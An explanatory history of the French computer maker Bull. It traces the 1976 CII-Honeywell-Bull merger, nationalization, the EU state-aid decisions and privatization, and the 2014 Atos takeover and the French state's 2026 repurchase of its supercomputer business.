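# Bull and the French state: from the 1976 CII-Honeywell-Bull merger to the 2026 repurchase from Atos

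## The 1976 merger of CII and Honeywell-Bull

Bull is a French company that designs and builds supercomputers, and since 31 March 2026 the French state has owned all of it. Bull (2026) reported more than 3,000 employees, half of them in France, and 2025 revenue of about €720 million. Boursorama's *Supercalculateurs* (2026) reported that in October the company opened a new building at its factory in Angers, in western France, and announced that it had doubled its production capacity.

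A supercomputer is a machine in which thousands of processors work on one calculation at the same time. Supercomputers can forecast the weather or train AI models, and AFP's *French state buys nuclear supercomputer firm* (2026) lists nuclear weapons development among the uses of Bull's machines. An exascale supercomputer performs at least a billion billion calculations a second. Chips called accelerators, usually graphics processors, do most of the arithmetic. The machine Bull is to deliver to Finland in 2027 will use accelerators from the American firm AMD, according to Rahmoune's *Supercalculateurs : le géant français Bull décroche un contrat à 400 millions d'euros* (2026).

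French governments have tried several ways of keeping a computer maker under French control, including outright ownership. In 1976 they tried combining a French majority stake with a large American shareholder and a great deal of public money.

### From General Electric to Unidata

Bull began in Paris in 1931 as a maker of punched-card machines, using the patents of the Norwegian engineer Fredrik Rosing Bull. In the mid-1950s it started work on the Gamma 60, a large computer that could run several tasks at once. The design was expensive and the machine came out late. In its company history, Bull dates its financial difficulties from that project. In 1964 the American company General Electric bought half of the firm for $43 million. According to Time's *France*, President Charles de Gaulle had hoped for a "French solution" and reluctantly let General Electric in when nobody could find one.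 The old firm, Compagnie des Machines Bull, became a holding company for subsidiaries that General Electric controlled. General Electric then dropped two of Bull's computers from the product line.

France's other grievance was that in the mid-1960s the US government refused export licences for IBM and Control Data computers that the French atomic energy commission wanted. The refusal was intended to delay French work on a hydrogen bomb. France had lost control of its largest computer maker and could not count on buying what it needed from abroad. In July 1966 de Gaulle approved the Plan Calcul, a programme to create a national computer industry, and CII (Compagnie internationale pour l'informatique) was founded that December as its manufacturer. But CII built its first computers under licence from an American firm, Scientific Data Systems, and brought out its own large designs, the Iris 50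 and Iris 80, some years later.

CII's turnover rose from 234 million francs in 1967 to 1,450 million in 1974, while its share of the French market went from 3% to 12%, according to *Recherche scientifique, énergie atomique et informatique*, a Senate report on the 1976 budget (Chauty, 1975). Much of this growth came from the state. CII had supplied 16.5% of the computers in state administrations at the start of 1971 and 34% by the start of 1975, nearly three times its share of the French market as a whole. Over those four years, IBM's share of the state's computers fell from 46.5% to 36%, and Honeywell-Bull's fell from 16.3% to 9%.

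Honeywell-Bull was a former General Electric business that Honeywell, a Minneapolis-based maker of computers and control equipment, had taken over in 1970. France therefore had two sizeable computer makers. The state subsidized CII and favoured it in its purchases, while Honeywell-Bull answered to American shareholders but had a sales network across much of the world.

The government first looked for a partner elsewhere in Europe. CII joined the German company Siemens and the Dutch company Philips in an alliance called Unidata, which shipped its first computers in 1974. Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, an opponent of the Plan Calcul, became president that year. The electrical group CGE (Compagnie générale d'électricité), a shareholder in CII, objected to the prospect of its rival Siemens dominating European computing. In *Checkup Time III*, the American columnist Grosch attributed Unidata's troubles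 partly to Siemens's domination of the venture and partly to the economic slump. Grosch also reported that CII's chief executive had resigned in protest at the merger that replaced Unidata.

Unidata also had opponents inside the French industry. Jacques Stern, who later ran Bull, called it "un projet dément" (a mad project), in remarks that a critic quoted on the website Colidre. Stern thought a merger with Honeywell-Bull was the only credible option. He was well informed but hardly neutral, since he admitted that he had intervened personally while the government was deciding.

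### Who would own and steer the new company

Michel d'Ornano, the minister of industry, announced the merger on 12 May 1975. Until then Honeywell had owned 66% of Honeywell-Bull, according to Tech Monitor's *Honeywell Bull Inc inherits Honeywell computer empire*, and French capital the other 34%. Under the terms Chauty described, the state and CGE would buy 19% from Honeywell and put the shares into the French holding company, Compagnie des Machines Bull, giving it 53% and leaving Honeywell with 47%. Honeywell-Bull would then merge with CII to form CII-Honeywell-Bull (CII-HB), in which the holding company would also own 53%.

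The state's own stake in CII-HB was far smaller. It was paying for 9.5 of those 53 percentage points, which gave it about 18% of the holding company. The plan was to raise that 18% to a blocking minority, which in French company law is a little over a third of the votes, enough to veto changes to a company's statutes but not to run it. Even a third of the holding company would have given the state only about 18% of CII-HB.

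The majority of CII-HB belonged to a holding company in which the state was one shareholder among others, and the state gained control only with the nationalization of 1982. Two Encyclopedia.com entries get this wrong. *Bull SA* states that the French state itself owned 53% of CII-HB, and *Compagnie des Machines Bull SA* treats Bull as government-owned from 1976.

The shareholdings determined who appointed the management but left open whose computers CII-HB would build, so the partners set up a joint product committee. CII-HB and Honeywell Information Systems, Honeywell's computer subsidiary, would stay independent of each other but coordinate their ranges. The committee would adopt recommendations by majority vote, and the company with the larger turnover would hold the majority. D'Ornano told senators on 30 October 1975 that the Americans would have a slight majority, but that the committee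 had no power of decision. Its recommendations had to respect the shareholders' agreement on research and development, and then went to the management and board of each company.

CII-HB could therefore turn down a common product, but it might not have been able to afford to, because it would have had to pay for an alternative by itself instead of sharing development costs with its partner. Chauty thought the new company's potential independence would depend largely on the committee's decisions and the underlying shareholder agreement. CII-HB also inherited machines from Honeywell, Honeywell-Bull, the General Electric years and CII, and according to Bull, it was difficult to build a coherent strategy around them.

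The French side also obtained protection against a change of American partner, which Bull had already experienced in 1970. If Honeywell gave up its stake in Honeywell Information Systems, or moved significantly closer to another industrial group with a substantial computer business, the French shareholders could either sell their share of CII-HB to Honeywell Information Systems or buy out its share. If they remained shareholders, CII-HB would keep the right to use Honeywell's patents on the existing terms. This was a sensible protection, but patents cover only existing inventions, and a computer maker in the 1970s also needed the next range of machines.

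### What the state paid

Chauty listed the costs "according to certain information", so they are estimates made before the merger took effect. The state would pay 125 million francs for its Honeywell-Bull shares and 1,200 million in operating subsidy to CII-HB. Another 765 million would cover CII's accounts for 1975 and up to the merger on 15 March 1976. Finishing CII's large X4 computers would cost 250 million. The four sums total 2,340 million francs.

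The price of 125 million francs for 9.5% of Honeywell-Bull valued the whole company at about 1,320 million, and the subsidy alone came close to that amount. The 765 million for CII's last months was more than half of its 1974 turnover. Chauty understandably wondered whether the terms were too favourable to Honeywell, which received cash for a fifth of the business and kept 47% of a larger one that the French treasury had committed to support.

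The subsidy was to run over four years. Chauty's report lists the yearly instalments as 50, 450, 150 and 100 million francs, which add up to 750 million instead of 1,200 million. The first figure must be a misprint, since an instalment of 500 million would give the correct total. D'Ornano's testimony supports this, because he promised senators that the aid would shrink each year, from 400 million to 100 million, and a rise from 50 million to 450 million would have contradicted him. He contrasted this decline with the steadily rising aid of earlier years. The subsidy averaged 300 million a year, about what the state had spent on aid to the computer industry in 1974 (310 million, by Chauty's figures).

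In addition to the 2,340 million francs in cash, there were 4,000 million francs of orders from the public sector. The orders should not be counted as a gift, because the state received computers in return and would have bought computers from somebody anyway. Their cost to the state depends on how much worse or more expensive CII-HB's machines were than the alternatives, and Chauty did not estimate that.

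The state also promised to compensate CII-HB if public orders fell short of the forecast. The parties assumed that 55% of the value of an order covered fixed costs, such as factories and salaried staff, and 45% covered the variable costs of making the machines. If public orders fell 100 million francs short of the forecast, the state would add 55 million to the subsidy. If they exceeded it by 100 million, the subsidy would fall by 55 million, leaving CII-HB with 45 million of the excess. The example below uses an invented forecast of 1,000 million francs (all figures in millions of francs).

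| Public orders | Change in subsidy | Total received | Variable costs | Left for fixed costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | +55 | 955 | 405 | 550 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 450 | 550 |
| 1,100 | −55 | 1,045 | 495 | 550 |

The last column is constant because, for a forecast *F* and actual orders *A*, CII-HB receives *A* + 0.55(*F* − *A*) and spends 0.45*A* on making the machines, which leaves 0.55*F* whatever *A* is. If the cost shares were right, the company carried no risk on the volume of its sales to the state, and could earn more only by selling to private customers or cutting its costs.

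The rule also made buying from IBM more expensive for the state. Suppose a ministry was choosing between IBM and CII-HB machines, each priced at 100 million francs. Choosing IBM would cost the state as a whole 55 million francs more, because it would have to pay CII-HB a higher subsidy. A finance ministry that understood the contract had good reason to press other departments to buy French, even where their engineers preferred something else.

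The merger excluded about 540 CII support staff in the Paris region, the company's military and minicomputer divisions, and its factories at Toulouse and Les Andelys. According to another Senate report, *Recherche scientifique et technique* (Fleury, 1976), the government placed the remains of CII in a new holding company with the electronics group Thomson, and promised one of its subsidiaries 200 million francs over four years to continue making CII's large computers and to build minicomputers. This money was in addition to the funding Chauty listed.

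### Rescue or surrender

People at the time disagreed about which company had taken over the other. Time wrote that France had given up a "chimera" and that an American company had taken over a French computer firm for the second time in two decades. Grosch wrote that CII had bought control of Honeywell-Bull, but predicted that CII would dissolve. Nine days after d'Ornano's announcement, Champeix, Méric and colleagues (1975) demanded a parliamentary inquiry on behalf of the Socialist senators, in *Proposition de résolution tendant à la création d'une commission d'enquête parlementaire*. Another group of senators made a similar demand, which the Sénat printed in its 1975–76 session.

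The government's economic argument for the merger was that a computer manufacturer needed at least 10% of the world market. Customers mostly rented computers, so a manufacturer had to pay to build a machine long before the rents repaid it, and the government held that a company with a smaller share could not finance this. CII-HB would have 11%. The government argued that the European industry could not reach 10% even if its companies combined.

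The reasoning about rental is sound, but the figures support the government's case less than it claimed. Chauty gave no breakdown of the 11%. If it included machines that Honeywell sold under its own name, it was an argument for staying close to Honeywell and little evidence of how an independent French company would fare. The 1,200 million francs in the government's contract were also meant to bring CII-HB up to the turnover at which it would be normally profitable. A company already safely past the critical size should not have needed them. CII-HB earned $29 million on sales of $1.3 billion in 1980, according to *Bull SA*, and lost money the year after.

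Chauty supported the merger. He valued Honeywell-Bull's commercial network and considered the public expense fully justified, though he expected CII's side of the business to need five or six years to break even. He objected to the policy that had made the merger necessary. He argued that a computer company depends on its ability to sell, and that the government, badly advised by its senior officials, had refused to see this and had made repeated commercial mistakes until CII was in a "catastrophic" position. His annexes partly support this criticism. They show that CII had done well where the state chose the supplier and much less well elsewhere, as one would expect of a firm with good engineers and a protected customer. But CII had also quadrupled its share of the French market in seven years, so "catastrophic" describes its finances better than its sales.

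Hugues de l'Estoile, the director general of industry, defended the decision in an article that Fleury annexed to his report. He wrote that France had gained a worldwide sales network and the largest computer group in Europe, and would share development costs with Honeywell while keeping the technical skills that the Plan Calcul had built up. He granted that this was expensive. He also argued that state aid should be limited and temporary, and that the industry should beware of the false comfort of the home market. The order guarantee is hard to reconcile with that last principle, since it assured the company of sales to the French public sector.

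Fleury compared France with Japan, where domestic makers had supplied 55% of installed computers by value and IBM 30%. In France IBM had 54.5% and CII 14%. Three Japanese state programmes described in his annexes had budgets equivalent to 150, 540 and 670 million francs, or 1,360 million together, well under the cash cost of the French merger. But Japan also had several large electronics groups competing with one another, and it did not fully open its market to American computers and capital until December 1975. France had only one subsidized maker, and IBM was long established there, so it could not have achieved the same result with the same sum.

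French writers drew opposite conclusions about the Plan Calcul. Jean-Michel Quatrepoint and Jacques Jublin published a book in 1976 whose subtitle refers to the Bull affair and the "assassination" of the Plan Calcul, which implies that a viable programme was deliberately ended. Jean-Pierre Brulé blamed the government's involvement in his 1993 book *L'informatique, malade de l'Etat* (roughly "Computing, sick from the state"). Kuo (2022), in *Plan Calcul*, used the programme's archives and came closer to Brulé's view. The government had wanted to avoid creating an arsenal, meaning an industry that lives on state money and state orders, but it became CII's funder, entrepreneur and client.

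That finding weakens the claim that CII was a healthy national champion when it was merged. It does not settle the charge of assassination, which also concerns Unidata, the one scheme that might have given CII a large market outside the French administration. The government abandoned Unidata the year after it delivered its first machines, before anyone could know whether enough customers in Germany, the Netherlands and France would buy them.

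## Nationalization, subsidies and privatization, 1982 to 2004

Four years after the merger, CII-HB had the prospect of another European alliance. In 1979 the glass and materials group Saint-Gobain bought CGE's 20% of Compagnie des Machines Bull, the holding company above CII-HB, and the next year it took control of the holding company. It also built up a stake of about a third in Olivetti, the Italian maker of office equipment. *Rapport d'information* (Blin, Chamant and colleagues, 1985), a report for the Senate's finance committee, described the three companies as complementary, since Saint-Gobain had money and managers, CII-HB knew large computers, and Olivetti was good at selling small ones. CII-HB was less keen because it feared that Olivetti would get the fast-growing office market and leave it with the mainframes.

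### Nationalizing a company with an American shareholder

The French left had included Honeywell-Bull in its nationalization programme since 1973, and François Mitterrand renewed the promise in his 1981 presidential campaign. According to Brooks, in *Mitterrand's France*, the new Socialist government wanted nationalized industry to create jobs, win back the French market from foreign firms and capture markets abroad. But Honeywell's contract with its French partners entitled it to about $250 million if the state nationalized CII-HB, well above the company's total capitalization. Michel Charzat, the Socialist Party's spokesman on the public sector, suggested that the state would leave Honeywell's share alone if Honeywell agreed to work with it.

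The government also had to consider how much CII-HB depended on Honeywell's technology. Brooks wrote that it depended on Honeywell for all its technology, which was probably an overstatement, since the company had inherited CII's engineers. But Francis Lorentz, who arrived in 1982 and later became chief executive, said in an interview summarized by Tech Monitor that 60% of its products had come from the United States when nationalization forced the break with Honeywell.

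The nationalization law of 11 February 1982 named Saint-Gobain, which was at the top of CII-HB's ownership chain, but not CII-HB itself. Saint-Gobain's change of ownership gave Honeywell the right to demand that the French side buy out its 47% of CII-HB. Under a deal of 21 April, Compagnie des Machines Bull bought 27.1% from Honeywell for $150 million, which left Honeywell with 19.9%. Honeywell did not take part in later capital increases, and its share fell to 3%.

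France paid less than $250 million mainly because it bought fewer shares. At the same price per share, the full 47% would have cost $260 million. The dollar rose from 6.10 to 6.80 francs before France paid in June, which added about 110 million francs to the cost and brought it to 1,026 million.

Little of this came directly from the treasury. The government made Saint-Gobain write off 520 million francs it had lent Bull and withdraw from electronics altogether. Bull's minority shareholders exchanged their shares for bonds worth 798.5 million francs, after which the state held 96.7% of the holding company. Bull itself had issued the bonds and paid the interest on them for two years.

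The Olivetti alliance ended when Saint-Gobain withdrew. In November 1983 the French side sold 23% of Olivetti at 3,000 lire a share, and a month later the American telephone company AT&T bought shares at 4,300. Blin and colleagues estimated the lost gain at more than 400 million francs and called the episode one of the gravest industrial mistakes since 1981. They were senators hostile to nationalization, and Olivetti's success after 1982 made the sale look worse in hindsight. Even so, this was the second time in a decade that a French government had ended a European computer alliance before it had been properly tried.

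The government wanted a single national computer maker, so it had Bull take over SEMS and Transac. SEMS was the minicomputer business that the state had separated from CII in 1976 and given to Thomson. Transac, a CGE subsidiary, made terminals. Bull paid 15 million francs for SEMS and 265 million for Transac. Together with Thomson's peripherals department, they amounted to almost a fifth of Bull's turnover and added to its overlapping products and sales teams. Lorentz considered the takeovers necessary but said they had come at the worst possible moment. He estimated that Bull spent half its effort supporting past choices.

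Bull still needed foreign technology. Its new licence agreement with Honeywell required payments of about $160 million up to 1987, more than the price of the shares. Under the earlier agreements, it had paid nothing for licences. Bull also distributed the largest computers made by NEC of Japan, and licensed office workstations and a scientific minicomputer from two small American firms. It had hoped to be the only supplier offering French laboratories such a minicomputer "sous emballage tricolore" (in tricolour packaging), but Matra, another state-controlled company, then made a similar deal with Norsk Data of Norway.

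Bull lost 1,351 million francs in 1982, 625 million in 1983 and 489 million in 1984. Over those three years it received 2,500 million in state capital and 1,150 million in loans on favourable terms, in total about 1,200 million more than it lost. It more than doubled its annual investment and, according to Lorentz, reached financial stability in 1985.

### Honeywell, Zenith and the losses

In 1986 Honeywell decided to leave the computer business, which put at risk a large part of Bull's product range and its access to the American market. In 1987 Bull bought a stake in that business, with the consent of the industry minister, Alain Madelin. Lorentz later admitted that Bull had little money and no strong reputation in the United States.

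The new firm, Honeywell-Bull Inc, had 20,500 employees and annual sales of nearly $1.9 billion. Tech Monitor reported that Bull paid $131 million for 42.5%, NEC paid $46 million for 15%, and Honeywell kept 42.5%. Honeywell had priced the business at $527 million, and the new firm owed the remaining $350 million, two-thirds of the price, which it would have to repay from its own earnings. Bull also had an option to raise its stake to 65.1% after two years. In 1989 Bull bought another American company, the personal-computer maker Zenith Data Systems.

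Bull made a net profit in 1988, then none for years. Its sales fell from 35 billion francs in 1990 to 30 billion in 1992, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 12 October 1994 concerning the grant of State aid* (1994), and it made an operating loss in each of those years. The government acknowledged in its reply to Deprez, in *Question écrite n° 10796*, that net losses over three years reached 15 billion francs. At the end of 1992 Bull owed more than 10 billion francs, 27 times its shareholders' funds of 375 million. Those funds included an advance of 2.5 billion that the state paid only in February 1993. Without the advance, Bull's liabilities exceeded its assets by about 2.1 billion.

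Some of Bull's problems were common to the whole industry. Its mainframes ran on its own operating systems, GCOS 7 and GCOS 8, so customers who had written programs for them could not easily move to another manufacturer. As standard microprocessors and the Unix operating system spread, customers gained cheaper alternatives, and more of the profit went to component suppliers and software firms. Lorentz pointed out that the world's ten largest suppliers had together lost $10 billion in a year, and he thought Bull had done better than some of them.

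The Commission compared Bull unfavorably with IBM and the American minicomputer maker DEC. Both also made net losses in 1991 and 1992, but in two of the three years from 1990 to 1992 each generated enough cash from its operations to pay for its investments, while Bull needed new capital throughout. The shift away from mainframes explains why Bull's sales and margins fell, but not why it was so much less able than its larger rivals to pay for the adjustment.

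The acquisitions explain much of Bull's losses. Zenith Data Systems lost more money than any other division and was too small to compete on price in personal computers. Bull's financial charges reached 5% of turnover in 1992, or about 1.5 billion francs, before restructuring costs. The Commission kept the losses of individual divisions confidential, so the share due to Zenith or to the former Honeywell business is unknown.

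State ownership harmed Bull more slowly. Blin and colleagues had found that, while guaranteed public orders protected its sales, Bull had run its factories below capacity, delivered late and sold machines that broke down unacceptably often. Lorentz complained that politicians and the press worried customers and helped competitors by debating Bull's strategy in public. By 1994 the government itself described Bull as too dependent on the state. The state had also financed years of losses that private shareholders would probably have refused to cover, at least unless Bull closed or sold more of its business.

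### Would a private investor have paid?

European law treats public money for a company as state aid if it gives that company an advantage, distorts competition and affects trade between member states. A government may still invest in a company it owns. To distinguish an investment from a subsidy, the European Commission asks whether a private investor in the same position would have provided the money.

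In July 1992 the European Commission found that 4 billion francs of capital for Bull was state aid, but approved it along with 2.68 billion francs for research. One reason, The Independent's *Heseltine attacks EC approval of state aid for Bull* reported, was that it expected Bull's market share to fall from 2.1% to 1.8%. Michael Heseltine, the British trade minister, warned of a subsidy race. The British company ICL, which was still profitable, complained that such aid encouraged other underperforming firms to ask for the same. Both had a point, because the Commission's reasoning made it easier to subsidize a declining company than one that threatened its competitors.

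The 1994 case concerned 11.1 billion francs from the state and France Télécom, the public telephone operator. They had advanced 2.5 billion in February 1993 without an approved restructuring plan. In December they decided to add 8.6 billion and paid 5.5 billion of it immediately. These payments were illegal regardless of their merits, because France had not waited for the Commission's approval. In January 1994 the Commission ordered France to stop the payments.

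The Commission asked whether Bull's finances were sound, whether its debts allowed a normal return within a reasonable time, and whether it could have raised similar sums on the capital markets. It answered no to all three, because Bull had falling sales, three years of operating losses and almost no equity. It also compared the money being put into Bull with the cash the company was likely to generate and its value at the end of 1995, and found the return too low. By Bull's own projections, most of the 8.6 billion would have disappeared by the end of the restructuring.

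A capital increase can also pass if private shareholders contribute in proportion to their holdings and their stake is economically significant. IBM declined to contribute, and its holding fell from 5.68% to 2.1%. NEC put in 379 million francs to keep its 4.4% stake, but this was only about 3% of the total. The Commission also suspected that NEC was paying for access to French public contracts.

France's main defence was that closing Bull would cost the state more than rescuing it. This calculation treated all Bull's debts as the state's own. For example, if a company with assets of 4 billion francs and debts of 10 billion closes, its creditors lose 6 billion, while a shareholder with limited liability loses only shares that are already worthless. If the shareholder counts the 6 billion as its own loss, injecting 5 billion appears to save 1 billion. The Commission rejected France's argument,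 saying it confused the state's role as an owner with its responsibility for social policy. France replied that its courts could make an owner liable for more than its capital. The Commission answered that a private owner facing that liability would have acted much sooner.

France also cited the support Siemens had given its computer subsidiary and the 1 billion francs Olivetti had raised from shareholders. Bull, by contrast, had received more than 15 billion francs since 1991. Siemens could use a computer business within a much larger electronics group, and Olivetti had been making operating profits.

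Once the Commission had decided that the money was aid, it could still approve it as support for the development of an economic activity. Approval required a credible plan to make Bull viable, limits on the harm to competitors, and aid no larger than necessary. Bull was cutting jobs, closing factories and handing the final assembly of its desktop computers to the American company Packard Bell. Its net loss fell from 1,980 million francs in the first half of 1993 to 843 million in the first half of 1994, but the 1994 figure excluded 700 million francs of restructuring provisions. With those included, the loss fell by only about a fifth.

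The Commission's consultants thought Bull could survive as a broad computer manufacturer only if it found a strong industrial partner and left state control before the end of 1995. The Commission could not order a privatization, because European treaty law is neutral between public and private ownership, but the French government already intended one. The Commission therefore approved the 11.1 billion on condition that, as part of that privatization, an industrial partner bought a significant stake or Bull disposed of certain activities.

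France assured the Commission that this would be the last payment to Bull. The Commission recorded the assurance but did not make it a binding condition. It prohibited only further aid that broke European law, so France could still apply again.

### Privatization and the second rescue

France privatized Bull as promised. In 1995 and 1996 it opened the company's capital to NEC, the American electronics company Motorola, the Japanese group Dai Nippon Printing and France Télécom, and in 1997 Bull's shares began trading on the stock exchange. By 2002 the state held 16.3%, while NEC, Motorola and France Télécom held 16.9% each, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 13 November 2002* (2003). Bull had returned to profit in 1995 but made a loss again in 1999. It had invested heavily in Internet services, and when technology shares collapsed it could not find an outside buyer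 for its loss-making services division, Integris.

The state then lent Bull €450 million in three instalments: €100 million on 31 December 2001, €150 million in May 2002 and €200 million in June. France again paid the first instalment before notifying the Commission. About €134 million covered operating losses. Most of the rest repaid banks and bondholders or was available to repay them, so the public took over risks that private lenders no longer wanted. The Commission authorized the loan as short-term rescue aid and required repayment by 17 June 2003, although France had already said that Bull could not repay it from its own resources.

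Bull missed the deadline. In October 2003 the competition commissioner, Mario Monti, said he had no choice but to go to court because France had not recovered the money, according to Agence Europe's *Commission takes Bull case to Court of Justice* (2003). The Commission brought the case in November. Three months later France proposed that Bull repay the loan and that the state then pay Bull €517 million, the same sum with interest. The news brief *INFORMATION TECHNOLOGY* called this a "virtual transaction", and in economic terms it came close to cancelling the debt.

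In return, Bull would give the state 23.5% of its consolidated current profit before tax for eight years, starting with 2005. France valued this right at €50–60 million, so it put the real aid at no more than €467 million, or about 90% of the debt. Private holders of €204 million in convertible bonds were giving up a similar proportion. But *Commission Decision of 1 December 2004 on the State aid* (2005) rejected the comparison. The state's claim was overdue rescue aid, and the European Commission held that a private investor would not have given up such a claim or paid out the same amount again to settle it. Shareholders and former bondholders supplied about €61 million of new capital, less than an eighth of the state's payment.

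A company could normally receive restructuring aid only once in ten years. The Commission had said in 2002 that Bull would become eligible again at the end of 2004. It now admitted that this was a mistake, because the ten years should have been counted from the end of the earlier restructuring in 1995. It made an exception because the scale of the Internet crash had been unforeseeable and beyond Bull's control. Elsewhere in the same decision, it blamed Bull's difficulties above all on poor technological choices and unsuccessful markets. Both explanations can be true, but an exception for circumstances "for which the company is not responsible" looks generous given that finding.

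Bull had by then shrunk, from 44,500 employees in 1990 to 11,500 in 1999. It held about 3% of the server market in the 15 countries that made up the EU before May 2004. It planned to replace its GCOS machines with servers built around Intel's Itanium processors, and to concentrate on its most loyal customers, in government, defence and telecommunications. The state's direct stake had fallen to 2.9%.

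The rescue restored Bull's finances. Bull (2009) reported net cash of €302 million at the end of 2008. It is unclear how much the company eventually paid the state under the profit clause. Its operating profit was €27.8 million in 2007 and €30.1 million in 2008, and 23.5% of that would be about €6.5 million and €7.1 million. At that rate, the state would have received roughly €54 million over eight years, about a tenth of the aid. But the clause applied to profit after financing costs, and Bull's net profit was only about €5 million a year, so the actual total may have been lower.

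### What the rescues cost

Politicians have given very different totals for the public money spent on Bull, partly because they counted support for different companies over different periods.

| Estimate | Companies | Period | Money included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.5 billion francs | Bull | Nationalization to end of 1992 | Capital from the state and France Télécom |
| 11.1 billion francs | Bull | 1993–94 | Capital from the state and France Télécom |
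| 42 billion francs | CII, SEMS, Honeywell-Bull and Bull | 25 years to end of 1992 | Capital and research aid |
| €10 billion | Bull and, in effect, its predecessors | 1965–2003 | "Subsidies", with no breakdown |

The 13.5 billion figure comes from the industry minister's December 1993 reply to the deputy Mesmin, in *Question écrite n° 7003*. Mesmin had asked about the 42 billion figure, which he took from Jean-Pierre Brulé's book. The minister answered that it was difficult to consolidate capital and research aid across several companies into one sum. Mesmin gave the 42 billion figure in "francs actuels" (present-day francs), which suggests that, unlike the official figure, it was adjusted for inflation.

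The €10 billion figure comes from Bourg-Broc (2004), who wanted Bull to repay some or all of the money, in *Question écrite n° 32536*. He added 41.5 billion francs for 1965–1992 to €3 billion for 1992–2003, which makes about €9.3 billion. He may also have counted some money twice, because the aid decisions from 1992 to 2002 reach nearly €3.2 billion only if they include the 4 billion francs of capital for 1991 and 1992, which belongs to his first period.

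The official figures are a better guide to the state's years as owner and the rescue that followed. The two capital totals add up to 24.6 billion francs, or €3.75 billion, and the 2004 aid brings the sum to about €4.27 billion. This sum excludes the €450 million loan because the 2004 payment replaced it. It is not adjusted for inflation and leaves out research grants and subsidized loans. It also does not deduct what the state received from selling its shares or from the profit clause.

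## Atos's purchase of Bull and the state's repurchase, 2014 to 2026

By 2014 Bull belonged almost entirely to private investors. On 26 May that year Atos, a French group that ran computer systems for companies and governments, offered to buy it for €4.90 a share in cash, 22% above the last closing price. Atos (2014) valued Bull's shares, including those that bondholders could still claim, at about €620 million.

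Two investment companies that together held 24.2% of Bull had already agreed to sell. Atos (2014) said in its June filing that Orange, formerly France Télécom, would sell its 8% and that the public investment bank BPI would sell its 3.26%, worth about €20 million at the offer price. Through BPI, the state was supporting the sale of a company it had rescued a decade earlier. On 11 August, Atos (2014) announced that the offer had succeeded. According to Atos's *Announcement of a project of buyout offer followed by a squeeze-out* (2014), the group held 95.56% by October and planned to buy out the remaining shareholders.

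### What Atos bought

Bull had 9,200 employees in more than 50 countries and 2013 revenue of €1,262 million. About €500 million of that revenue came from running and maintaining customers' systems, and about €300 million from systems integration, which means making software and machines from different suppliers work together. Atos planned to put Bull's supercomputers and security products into a new unit under the Bull name, with revenue of about €500 million.

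Atos wanted Bull for its technology in cloud computing, security and the analysis of very large data sets. It expected the market for such analysis to grow by about 40% a year and thought a significant part of the work required supercomputer technology. Bull was the European leader in that technology, and Atos, with revenue of €8.6 billion, could sell it to many more customers than Bull could.

Atos promised its shareholders savings of €80 million a year. It expected €30 million to come from speeding up a cost-cutting plan that Bull had already begun, €30 million from overheads, and €20 million from purchasing and property. Almost any two merging IT companies could have made savings of this kind, which became relevant twelve years later, when officials argued that Bull could leave Atos without harming either business.

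### Atos's debts and the nuclear deterrent

In 2018 Atos bought the American IT company Syntel for $3.4 billion and borrowed the entire price. Until then Atos had grown through acquisitions without relying on debt. Syntel's profits were too small to cover the loan payments, according to the Assemblée nationale's *La prédation des capacités productives françaises par les fonds spéculatifs* (2026), the final report of a parliamentary inquiry into speculative funds. Atos lost nearly €3 billion in 2021 and €1 billion in 2022, and its shares fell from €76 in January 2021 to about €6 at the end of 2023, according to Portail de l'IE's *Atos Due Diligence* (2023). Atos had seven chief executives between 2019 and 2025.

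Atos held talks with the Czech investor Daniel Kretinsky, David Layani of the French consultancy Onepoint, and the aircraft maker Airbus, which considered buying a group of businesses that included the supercomputers. All of these talks failed. In early 2024 Atos, which had about €5 billion of debt and was close to default, asked the government's committee for companies in difficulty to help it negotiate with its creditors.

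On 24 October 2024 the commercial court in Nanterre approved a rescue plan for Atos. Claire Cheremetinski, deputy head of the Treasury, described its terms to the inquiry in April 2026 (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 36*, 2026). Creditors converted nearly €3 billion of debt into shares and exchanged another €2 billion for loans that Atos could repay later. Atos also raised €1.75 billion in new loans and share capital.

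The creditors became Atos's main shareholders, but whether they control it is disputed. Three British and American hedge funds and the Dutch bank ING together hold between 25% and 30% of the shares, and small investors hold most of the rest. Aurélie Trouvé, the left-wing deputy who wrote the inquiry's report, argued that this gives the four effective control. Cheremetinski answered that each held well under 10% and that they had no common strategy beyond protecting their money.

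This disagreement mattered legally because the Treasury would have had to review the change of ownership if foreign investors, alone or acting together, had crossed 10% of the votes. It concluded that they were not acting together and opened no review. Large holders with a quarter of the votes can dominate a company whose other shareholders are scattered, but only if they vote alike. The evidence that the large holders coordinate comes mainly from trade unions.

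Atos's troubles concerned the state because the company owned Bull's supercomputer business. France no longer tests nuclear weapons by exploding them and relies on computer simulation instead. Its atomic energy commission, which the United States had denied computers in the 1960s, uses Bull's machines in its weapons programmes. The Sénat's finance committee described the business as the only one in Europe able to produce supercomputers and called it critical to the credibility of the nuclear deterrent. A disorderly bankruptcy could have dispersed the engineers or put the company up for sale to a foreign buyer.

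### The repurchase

The state first bid for more of Atos than it eventually bought. In June 2024 it offered €700 million for three businesses, according to CRN's *French state offers Atos €500m to acquire Advanced Computing activities*. Advanced Computing made the supercomputers, while Mission-Critical Systems and Cybersecurity Products included sensitive work for the armed forces. Alexis Zajdenweber, who heads the agency that manages the state's shareholdings, later said that French industrial companies had joined the offer and were to take Mission-Critical Systems and Cybersecurity Products. In November the state made a new offer for Advanced Computing alone.

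The published prices are enterprise values, meaning the price of a business's shares plus its debts minus its cash. For example, if a business with an enterprise value of €400 million owes €50 million and holds €20 million in cash, its shares cost €370 million. The prices also include earn-outs, additional payments the buyer makes only if the business achieves agreed results.

| Date | Step | Fixed part | Maximum with earn-outs | What the state would buy |
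|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 November 2024 | Non-binding offer | €500 million | €625 million | Advanced Computing |
| 2 June 2025 | Confirmatory offer | €300 million | €410 million | The same, without Vision AI |
| 31 July 2025 | Contract | €300 million | €410 million | The same as in June |
| 31 March 2026 | Completion | €300 million | €404 million | The same, without zData |

Atos (2024) published the first offer, which gave the state exclusive negotiating rights until the end of May 2025. The price then fell, mainly because Atos decided to keep Vision AI, a business that analyses video to detect abandoned luggage or monitor crowds. Atos (2025) said that Vision AI contributed more than a third of the operating margin of the businesses originally on offer. The maximum price fell by 34%, so the price per euro of profit stayed roughly the same. The fixed part fell by 40%, which raised the share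 of the price that depended on results from 20% to 27%.

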